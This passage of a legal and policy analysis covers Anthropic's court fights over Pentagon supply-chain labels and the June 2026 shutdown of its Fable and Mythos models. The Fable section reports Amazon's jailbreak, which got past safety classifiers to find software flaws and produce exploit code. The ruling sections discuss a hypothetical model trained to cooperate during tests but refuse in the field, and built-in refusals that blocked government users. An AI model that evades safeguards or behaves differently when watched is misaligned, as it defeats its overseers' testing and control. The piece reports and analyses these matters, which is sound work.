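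Harlow argued that the government may treat a company's speech as evidence of its intentions, which raises a harder problem. If a supplier announced that it would sabotage missions it considered immoral, the Pentagon could surely act on the announcement. Anthropic made no such threat, and it told Hegseth that it had not tried to interfere in any operation. A case in between would be an AI company whose leaders publicly condemn a lawful war while training the next model for the troops fighting it. Lin's ruling suggests that the Pentagon would need more than the criticism itself before labelling the company. She gives little guidance on how much more, and a cautious official might reasonably want that guidance before the next model arrives.

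Congress may settle part of this. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that next year's defense bill would bar the government from labeling a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. If Lin has read Section 3252 correctly, the law already forbids this, but an explicit ban would make it harder for other judges to disagree with her.

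### The Ninth Circuit appeal

The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 2 April. Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) mentioned talk of reviving the Pentagon's deal with Anthropic. The government did not ask for an emergency order suspending the injunction, which is surprising if officials believed that the injunction left the military's supply chain open to sabotage by Anthropic.

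Later that month Lin refused to pause her case during the appeal, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026). The Ninth Circuit did pause the appeal, with both sides' agreement. It said the D.C. Circuit's decision might "narrow the issues", according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026). The judges told the government to come back within 21 days of the end of the D.C. Circuit case.

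The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, but Anthropic's request for a rehearing kept that case open into November. The California appeal was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. That appeal concerns the temporary injunction, which Lin's August judgment has replaced. To undo her permanent order, the government would have to challenge that judgment. The Ninth Circuit would not have to follow the D.C. Circuit and would be interpreting a more narrowly worded law.

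## The D.C. Circuit ruling that the label was lawful

Anthropic's other case concerned the FASCSA label, which Lin could not review. Lawfare explained that a company has 60 days after receiving notice of an exclusion under that law to petition the D.C. Circuit. Three appeals judges then decide the case from the agency's record and oral argument, without a trial judge hearing it first. They ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September.

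### The refusal to suspend the label

Anthropic first asked for a stay, which would have suspended the label until the court decided the case. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April, with no dissent, in the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026). Courts considering a stay ask whether the challenger will probably win, whether it would suffer irreversible harm without one, and how a stay would harm the other side and the public. The judges called the legal issues "novel and difficult" and found little precedent to guide them. They did not decide whether Anthropic would probably win, and compared only the harms.

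The judges treated Anthropic's harm as mostly financial. The company also claimed that it was losing constitutional rights, but the judges saw no sign that the label had made it speak less, and they thought a hearing would help it only to keep contracts. Anthropic offered evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and the judges accepted that it might lose a lot and be unable to recover the money. But they also cited Amodei's public statement that the label would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, and his remark to employees that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes" and had pushed its app to second place in the App Store.

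The judges did not want to make the military prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor" of critical technology during the war with Iran. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets its AI in wartime, and found the Pentagon's interest stronger.

This overstates what a stay would have required. The Pentagon was already prolonging its use of Claude by up to six months, and had restarted that period six days earlier. A stay would not have obliged it to buy anything either, since Lin's injunction against the other label had left it free to change suppliers. The judges' point is stronger for contractors, because without a label the Pentagon would have had more trouble getting Claude out of the products it bought from them.

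Anthropic did get a fast schedule, with argument in six weeks. The judges also told both sides to address three questions. Two were about whether the court could hear the case yet, since the law allows review only of particular procurement actions. The third was whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates. Much of the final ruling depended on the answer to this third question.

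### The argument and the June refusal

The D.C. Circuit heard the case on 19 May, allowing each side 15 minutes. Reporters disagreed about how the judges would rule. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) described Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, as doubtful that judges could second-guess Hegseth. Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* predicted that the panel would probably find that the Pentagon had gone too far. Katsas and Rao cast the deciding votes to uphold the label, as Bloomberg's report had suggested they would.

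Two days after the argument, the judges asked for more briefs. Anthropic was still asking the Pentagon to reconsider the label. The Pentagon had sent the company its supporting evidence on 19 March, and the company had responded. Hegseth refused on 3 June, a day before the new briefs were due. The court then combined a second petition from Anthropic with the first and ordered another round of briefs, over Henderson's objection. Hegseth's refusal changed nothing for Anthropic at the time, but it later helped the government answer the complaint that he had skipped the required warning.

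### What it means to "manipulate" a product

FASCSA defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise ..." a product in order to spy through it or to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the way it works. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, criticizes the majority's reading of these words in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

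Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. Anthropic had argued that Congress was worried about hostile states and other bad actors, not about an American company with no foreign ties. Katsas replied that "any person" includes American companies. He gave the law's verbs their ordinary definitions, taking "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive or secrecy. He was willing to assume that Anthropic shapes Claude "with noble intentions", but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

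Katsas next had to show that Anthropic could do this to the Pentagon's copy of Claude. The company said it had no back door or kill switch. Katsas replied that it didn't need one, because it shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". An installed model doesn't change, so it soon becomes outdated, and the military has to keep accepting new models from a developer that decides what they will refuse. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the opinion also cited occasions when built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

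This is the most persuasive part of the ruling, because a developer's good intentions don't help the troops if its model refuses an order during a battle. Katsas also avoided the weakness in Michael's memorandum, which had warned that Anthropic might alter Claude during an operation. He needed only the undisputed fact that Anthropic trains its own models. Reuters quoted him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained" models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

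The evidence that this would happen is weaker. The best-documented refusals were at the CDC, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and the Pentagon tests each model before installing it. But Katsas did not need to find that a failure was likely. He gave the Pentagon "more deference" because the case involved judgments about national security, and wrote that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks.

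Katsas was similarly deferential about milder measures. Anthropic had suggested limiting the label to projects that might involve autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He thought this would require a slow and expensive inquiry into every use of Claude by every main contractor, and that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break". That is reasonable, since contractors may not know where their software uses Claude. It is a less convincing argument against the simplest alternative, in which the Pentagon would end its own contracts with Anthropic and write a restriction into its suppliers' contracts.

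Katsas's definition is also very broad. Read literally, it covers fixing a bug, which is "manipulating" a product's design to "manipulate" its operation. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so any of them could pose a supply-chain risk under this definition. The defense secretary would then decide which to exclude. He would still have to make the written findings that the law requires, but a court as deferential as this one would seldom overrule him.

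### Henderson's dissent

Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, thought FASCSA did not authorize the label, so she did not need to decide whether the label also violated the Constitution.

Henderson's argument relies on a common rule for interpreting lists, that a vague word takes its meaning from the words around it. For example, a sign banning "knives, guns and other instruments" from a courtroom would not be understood to ban violins. In FASCSA, "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson concluded that it refers to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She found support in the law's legislative history, which she read as a response to "nefarious actors". On her reading, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

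She also said that, under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a limit on how its product works would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating it. The company that replaced Anthropic, she said, would then have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. CCIA similarly warned that the ruling could turn a defense against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers.

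The text partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, and a person can extract data without malice, which suggests that lawmakers did not want to require a bad motive for every act. But if "manipulate" covers any skillful control of a product, Congress had little reason to mention sabotage. Katsas's best evidence may be that the older law's definition required an "adversary", and Congress chose broader words for FASCSA in 2018.

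Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sided with Henderson. He argued that the majority relied too heavily on a dictionary, when Congress's own statements describe different threats. He conceded that legislative history cannot settle a case by itself, and many judges give it little weight when they think a statute's words are clear. But the three judges could not agree on what "manipulate" means here, which is a fair reason to look at what Congress was trying to prevent.

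### One model under both laws

A hypothetical case helps show how the San Francisco and Washington courts could reach different results without contradicting each other on the definitions. Suppose a company sells the Pentagon a model that helps plan drone missions. The company announces that the next version will refuse to select a human target unless an officer approves, then trains the model to do this and describes the change in the manual.

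Just Security pointed out that Section 3252 applies only to sabotage and similar acts by "an adversary". According to Lawfare, Congress passed the law after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks. Lawfare called the words in the law's definition "espionage verbs". The drone company has told its customer exactly what it is doing, so under Lin's reading it is neither an adversary nor a saboteur, and the Pentagon cannot label it.

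As Katsas reads FASCSA, the law covers the company even though it was open about everything and may have prevented a tragedy. On his reading, the company is a "person" that has manipulated the model's design by training it, and the model will deny the Pentagon a function by refusing the task. Henderson would find that the law does not cover the company, because it deceived nobody.

Two variations help show where the readings differ. In one, the company secretly trains the model to cooperate during the Pentagon's tests but refuse in the field. In the other, the company doesn't train the model to refuse anything, but its contract bars the Pentagon from using the model for strikes without an officer's approval.

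| What the company does | Section 3252 (Lin) | FASCSA (Katsas) | FASCSA (Henderson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly trains the model to refuse | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Secretly trains the model to refuse | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| Only restricts use by contract | Not covered | Covered if the company might build the limit into a later model | Not covered |

The contract-only case is closest to the two limits that Anthropic defended. A contract term doesn't change how a model works, so even on Katsas's definition the company has not yet manipulated anything. But FASCSA is about risk, and the Pentagon can argue that a supplier which insists on a limit may one day train its models to enforce it. That argument depends on predicting what the supplier will do, so the company's motives matter here, even if they are irrelevant to whether a trained refusal counts as manipulation.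 They are good evidence of whether the company would train a model to refuse without telling its customer.

Bot Mutiny reported that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, Section 3252, but that they did not control its reading of the broader one, FASCSA. If both readings stand, the Pentagon will have little reason to use Section 3252 against an American supplier, because FASCSA covers more conduct and more kinds of technology, and the court that reviews it has been friendlier to the government.

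### The missing warning

Katsas held that if Hegseth was wrong to skip FASCSA's advance notice, the mistake was harmless. By September Anthropic had seen the Pentagon's evidence, answered it and been turned down. Since it had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could not show that an earlier chance to respond would have helped.

Judges often reason this way because canceling a decision over an error that made no difference achieves little. Sending the case back might only have produced another letter with the same result, as Harlow had predicted for the other label.

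But the timing of a response can affect whether it succeeds. Hegseth announced the label as final on 27 February, before his staff had written down the reasons, and in June he also decided whether he had been right. A reply before the announcement would have reached him while he could still change his mind without embarrassment. The majority's approach also makes the requirement hard to enforce. An agency could skip the warning, listen to the company afterwards, refuse to change anything, and then cite that refusal as evidence that the warning would have been useless.

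Anthropic also made a Fifth Amendment claim, which did not depend on whether FASCSA required notice. The majority rejected it, holding that the need to move quickly let the Pentagon wait until after the exclusion to notify Anthropic and hear its response. Lin had found no such urgency in the same events, relying on the D.C. Circuit's Hesai decision, which was only five weeks old. The Pentagon's best answer is that it could be urgent to stop Claude from spreading into new systems even if removing it from old ones took months.

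### Two explanations for the same decision

The two courts disagree about why Hegseth acted. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion was a serious penalty, but he found no causal connection between them. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the "nub of this dispute was contractual".

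Katsas relied mainly on the timeline. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, but throughout 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon took no action against it and tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay on AI weapons and other dangers in January 2026, and acted only when the talks failed over the "any lawful use" clause. Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official act is lawful. He noted that the post also complained about how Anthropic did business and demanded access to its models for every lawful purpose.

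Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same years of good relations. She thought the public argument could explain the Pentagon's sudden distrust, but limits it had long accepted could not. Each judge ruled out one cause because it predated the trouble. But over the winter, Anthropic refused a demand that the Pentagon had not made in earlier years, and the refusal became a public fight. Both developments were new, so the earlier good relations cannot show which mattered more.

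The judges also asked somewhat different questions. Katsas considered whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for advocating AI safety and regulation, while Lin also considered what the company said about its two limits during the talks. They also assigned the burden of proof differently, which can decide a case with evidence on both sides. Lin had shifted the burden to the government, but Katsas left Anthropic to prove the cause.

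The judges also disagreed about the Pentagon's evidence. Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, began the ruling by calling the record "slim", while Katsas found that it amply supported the label. They differed over the Maduro raid, for example. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic had tried to interfere in operations, but the majority repeated Michael's statement that the episode had "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. The majority added that press reports in Anthropic's own filings described the company as raising concerns with Palantir.

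The courts reviewed different penalties, which explains some of the conflict between their rulings. Katsas reviewed only an exclusion from Pentagon purchasing, which a failed negotiation could plausibly explain. Lin reviewed other measures, such as an order to the Treasury to stop using Claude, and a contract dispute with the Pentagon is a much worse explanation for those.

But Lin also found that the Section 3252 label was retaliation, and this finding is hard to reconcile with Katsas's. Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day and relied on the same four-page memorandum for both. He is very unlikely to have issued one because of Anthropic's speech and the other only because of a contract term.

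The timing of the ultimatum supports Katsas, and Michael's complaint about publicity supports Lin. Both may be partly right. The refusal might have brought some penalty in any case, and the publicity might have made it harsher. In that case, the government should lose under Lin's test unless it can prove that a quiet refusal would have brought the same label. Henderson did not address the question, so two judges accept the Pentagon's explanation and one, Lin, rejects it.

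### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. Lawyers call a full-court rehearing "en banc", and courts reserve it for unusually important cases and for panel decisions that conflict with earlier ones. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) described four arguments in the petition:

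- The majority's definition gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive.
- Hegseth skipped a warning that Congress required, and the majority was wrong to call this harmless.
- Anthropic, an American company with a long record of government work, received less protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations".
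- The majority found no retaliation despite Hegseth's own attacks on Anthropic's "ideology" and "sanctimonious rhetoric".

The comparison with terrorist groups has a basis in the court's own decisions, although it sounds exaggerated. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit held that the State Department should have given an Iranian opposition group with an office in Washington notice and a chance to respond before designating it a terrorist organization, unless the government could show a particular need to act first. Anthropic says Hegseth showed no such need. This may be its best argument for a rehearing, because the full court could accept it by enforcing an existing rule, without deciding what Hegseth was thinking.

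Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that sided with the executive. Those cases show that the court is willing to overrule its own panels in favor of limits on presidential power. They are less helpful for estimating the odds because they don't include the petitions that the court refused. Henderson's dissent and the conflict with San Francisco improve Anthropic's chances, but the judges may hesitate to interfere in military purchasing.

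The court had not decided whether to grant a rehearing by 20 November, when Morse wrote. If it grants one, it would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the label would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it. They could then adopt Henderson's reading and strike down the label without deciding whether Hegseth retaliated. If the court denies a rehearing, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The justices would have more reason to take it if the Ninth Circuit upheld Lin, because two appeals courts would then disagree about one official's motive for signing two documents on the same day.

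### What is still in force

The four measures have ended up in different positions:

- **The FASCSA label** remains in force, with no end date. It keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts and out of subcontracts for Pentagon work.
- **The Section 3252 label** has no effect, because Lin canceled it.
- **Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic** has no effect either. The FASCSA label does not replace it, since the D.C. Circuit noted in April that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers.
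- **Trump's order to all agencies** still stands as a social media post, but Lin's judgment bars the agencies from enforcing it.

Civilian agencies can therefore buy Claude again. Defense contractors must keep Claude out of their military work unless they have an exemption, because Davies's deadline for removing it from that work passed four days after the ruling. A contractor can still use Claude for payroll or to write software for a hospital, but it would need an exemption to use Claude on a missile program.

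## Cooperation over Mythos and the export restrictions of June 2026

The day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA label, Anthropic announced a model that other parts of the government badly wanted to use. Over the next three months, the White House courted the company, forced its two newest models offline, and then let them return. The Pentagon defended the label in court throughout.

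### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at writing and understanding software, which also makes it good at finding mistakes in software, including ones that would let an attacker break in. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reports that Mythos had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, pointed out that these included some in every major operating system and web browser.

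Such a model can help a bank find and fix security flaws in its systems, or help a thief find them first. Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start before attackers got models this capable, so it did not release Mythos to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free usage.

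In *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, Masnick (2026) thought the announcement was probably somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution. People in the industry had told him the tool was useful but not magical. Officials took it very seriously. Treasury Secretary Bessent was among the first to raise the alarm and worked with White House chief of staff Susie Wiles to reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

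Agencies soon began asking the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos. The Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI* reported that Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, emailed Cabinet departments on 14 April to say his office was setting up protections that would allow them to use it. A budget office spokesperson then played this down, telling reporters that the office was only examining the model and was "not giving access to anything to agencies" (Nextgov's *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'* (2026)).

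On 17 April Amodei met Wiles and Bessent at the White House. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", and Anthropic also described it positively (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access*, 2026). When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he said, "I have no idea" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says*, 2026). Four days later he said that Anthropic was "shaping up" and that a deal with the Pentagon was possible. Lin later treated the Mythos talks as evidence against the government's claim that Anthropic was a security risk.

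### The NSA and the blacklist

The next steps after the meeting were supposed to concern departments other than the Pentagon. But two sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was already using Mythos. One said other parts of the department were using it too. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

The NSA may not have broken any rule, because the label concerns procurement, Glasswing members could get free usage, and Davies could grant exemptions. The Pentagon could also argue that searching its own networks for flaws is safer than relying on Claude in battle, where a refusal might get people killed. But an agency that believed Michael's description of Anthropic as a "hostile party" would be reckless to let the company's newest model search its networks for weaknesses. Trump's six-month phase-out does not explain the NSA's decision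 either, because Mythos was a new product and the agency had no need to phase it out.

Relations with the White House were also less smooth than the April statements suggested. In late May or early June, the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls. According to the White House, the company had given a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios, in *"They screwed us"* (2026), that the entity was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without being threatened. On either account, this was an embarrassing mistake for a company that often mentions the revenue it has given up by refusing Chinese-controlled customers.

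On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. Under it, developers could let federal officials examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release and could work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Participation was voluntary, and officials were still working out the details when Anthropic released its next model a week later.

### Three days of Fable

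On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of that model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to warn that Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way to get past a model's safeguards. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider and one of its largest investors. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

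The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of 12 June. An official said the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said it received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but no further details. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, warned Amodei by phone that a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei read it, saw that he would have to take the models offline, and called Lutnick back. Lutnick replied that taking them offline was the goal. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to both models, though Anthropic's older ones kept working.

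Officials were angry partly because some of them had vouched for Anthropic. One told Axios, "They screwed us," and accused the company of releasing Fable despite knowing that a jailbreak was possible. Others said it had failed to "honor" the executive order. Anthropic replied that it had explicit government approval to release Fable, and a source close to the company said officials had been told the launch date several times and had not objected. The complaint about the executive order is weak, since the order was voluntary, unfinished and seven days old. The complaint about jailbreaks is true but would apply to every AI company, because nobody knows how to make a model that users cannot jailbreak, as Anthropic had acknowledged at the launch.

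### How an export rule shut out Americans

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The department has regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was far broader, requiring a license before either model could go to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", as News Times (2026) quoted it.

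The second phrase is why an export rule applied inside the United States. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic needed a license to let a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa use Fable, just as it did for a user in Toronto. It also needed one for its own foreign engineers. The letter did not stop American citizens or permanent residents from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

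Lawyers doubted that Lutnick had this power. He cited a regulation on technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that officials feared this. But the letter also covered Britain and Canada, and he gave no facts to support the fear. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on these grounds.

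A second problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user in Toronto who types a question gets an answer but never receives the model itself. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, compared this to cloud computing, which the Commerce Department treated as a service outside its export rules in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. Those opinions are still on its website. A bill to give the department power over remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought it did not have that power yet.

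The department's best reply would be to cite "distillation", in which a rival developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this. Access can therefore give away some of a model's capabilities. But as the Harvard essay points out, a skilled engineer can also reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, and the department's rules still do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

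Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had and whether he had followed the public notice process in one of the laws he cited (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued five days later. The government withdrew the controls a week after the suit, which probably left the court with little reason to decide whether they were lawful.

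### How serious the weakness was

Fable relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin, so a user who gets past them has not necessarily obtained anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguished three kinds of jailbreak: minor ones, which only get a user into this margin; narrow harmful ones, which allow a particular dangerous task; and "universal" ones, which allow a whole class of dangerous tasks. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable.

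Anthropic classified Amazon's discovery as minor. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the code.

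Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outside cybersecurity experts also wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions network defenders ask every day. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she was not entirely independent.

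Officials could reply that even a limited bypass is a warning. Fable and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a bypass that revealed little this time might lead to one that revealed much more. Bypassing an older model's safeguards could expose less. This is a good reason to fix a weakness quickly, but it does not show that anyone had come close to the dangerous abilities.

Anthropic also gave officials some reason to think it was minimizing the problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on 12 June, mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and omitted the exploit code. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's initial position was that "this is not a real issue". A source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything.

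### The settlement

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but on Sunday, 14 June, Hegseth posted that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever" and that "every passing day" proved it right, Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon added that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

Sacks, by contrast, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release (Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*). Trump had softened too. In an interview Axios (2026) published on 19 June, Marc Caputo asked him whether he saw Anthropic or Amodei as a threat to national security. "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe," Trump said. He had come away from that week's G7 summit thinking Amodei was "nice" and "smart", and he thought the company had responded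 "very responsibly". He did not rule out using the Defense Production Act, but said he was not sure he would have to.

The technical talks were slower. Anthropic hoped to show it had already solved the problem, according to a US official, but the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wanted more fixes. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, reviewed the models' behavior under stress line by line with government specialists. He also spoke several times with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross was clashing with Bessent over the Treasury's large role in the response, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

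On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that the work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations at first, while Anthropic and the government discussed giving access to more partners, including foreign ones.

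The main technical change was a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also interrupts ordinary programming more often, because debugging a program can look much like searching for a way to break into it. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, the case for the shutdown was weaker than officials had suggested.

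Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to any model that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, and to assign staff to help test both. It would quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, provide computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary security standard for the industry. Anthropic had already been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

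Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. Under the draft, a jailbreak's score depends on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale might have helped in June, when officials and Anthropic may have been talking about different parts of the same problem. Amazon's technique was apparently simple to use, which would raise its score, but it seems to have added almost nothing to what other models offered.

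### How rivals fared

The government did not restrict GPT-5.5, although that model could find the same flaws. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar set by Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration first. This is a coherent reason to treat Fable differently, but it means the government was responding to what Fable might do if someone found a better jailbreak, since models it considered safe could also do what Amazon had demonstrated.

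OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a closer comparison. OpenAI announced the model on 26 June but, at the administration's request, temporarily limited it to a small group of government-approved customers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Before the launch, OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do. It accepted the limits but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

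OpenAI also faced restrictions on a powerful new model, despite its much better relations with the administration, which counts against the idea that officials cared only about Anthropic. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, so its customers had to wait for a new product. Anthropic got an order after hundreds of millions of people already had access to Fable, and its customers lost the product in the middle of their work. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic, which gave it a strong incentive to accept a voluntary request. One person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

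### A proportionate pause or a pretext

Just Security noted that some people suspected the government of targeting Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth's post made the suspicion easy to believe. Officials also complained about matters unrelated to software, such as Anthropic's choice of an outside expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might be an "attitude fix".

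The evidence for a pretext is otherwise thin. Lutnick and Bessent were not looking for a reason to break with Anthropic. Bessent had helped bring the company back into the White House, and both men helped end the dispute. Several companies had raised the alarm, including one with a large financial stake in Anthropic's success. The order did not cover the older Claude models, though a government trying to hurt the company could have included them. According to Axios, the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable's return in late June, so Hegseth's department could have objected for much longer if it had wanted to use a security review to punish Anthropic. A White House official said the Pentagon fight was "completely unrelated".

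The order seems disproportionate, though the concern behind it was real. Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, so much of the order's extra effect fell on allies and on foreigners living in the United States. Lutnick could have left Fable online and set a deadline for a better classifier. Amazon's report also makes it hard to justify including Mythos 5, because that model's vetted users were supposed to have fewer safeguards. The earlier dispute about the telecom company is a better reason for including it, but stricter rules on who could use the model would have dealt with that problem.

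The government followed little process in considering such alternatives. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said the law did not require one. He insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses models (S&P Global (2026)). Another official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, and it may well have, but it published none of them. Without them, the fairest conclusion is that officials were genuinely worried but used a much broader measure than the public evidence supports.

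The episode was awkward for both Anthropic and its critics. Masnick observed that investors who had accused the Biden administration of wanting to shut down powerful AI models were cheering as Trump did it. Two days before the order, Anthropic had published a proposal to let the government block dangerous models. It repeated on 12 June that the government should have this power, but only through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. Lutnick's letter, which was secret, took effect immediately and was addressed to one company, was close to the opposite of that process.

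### "Back on the right side"

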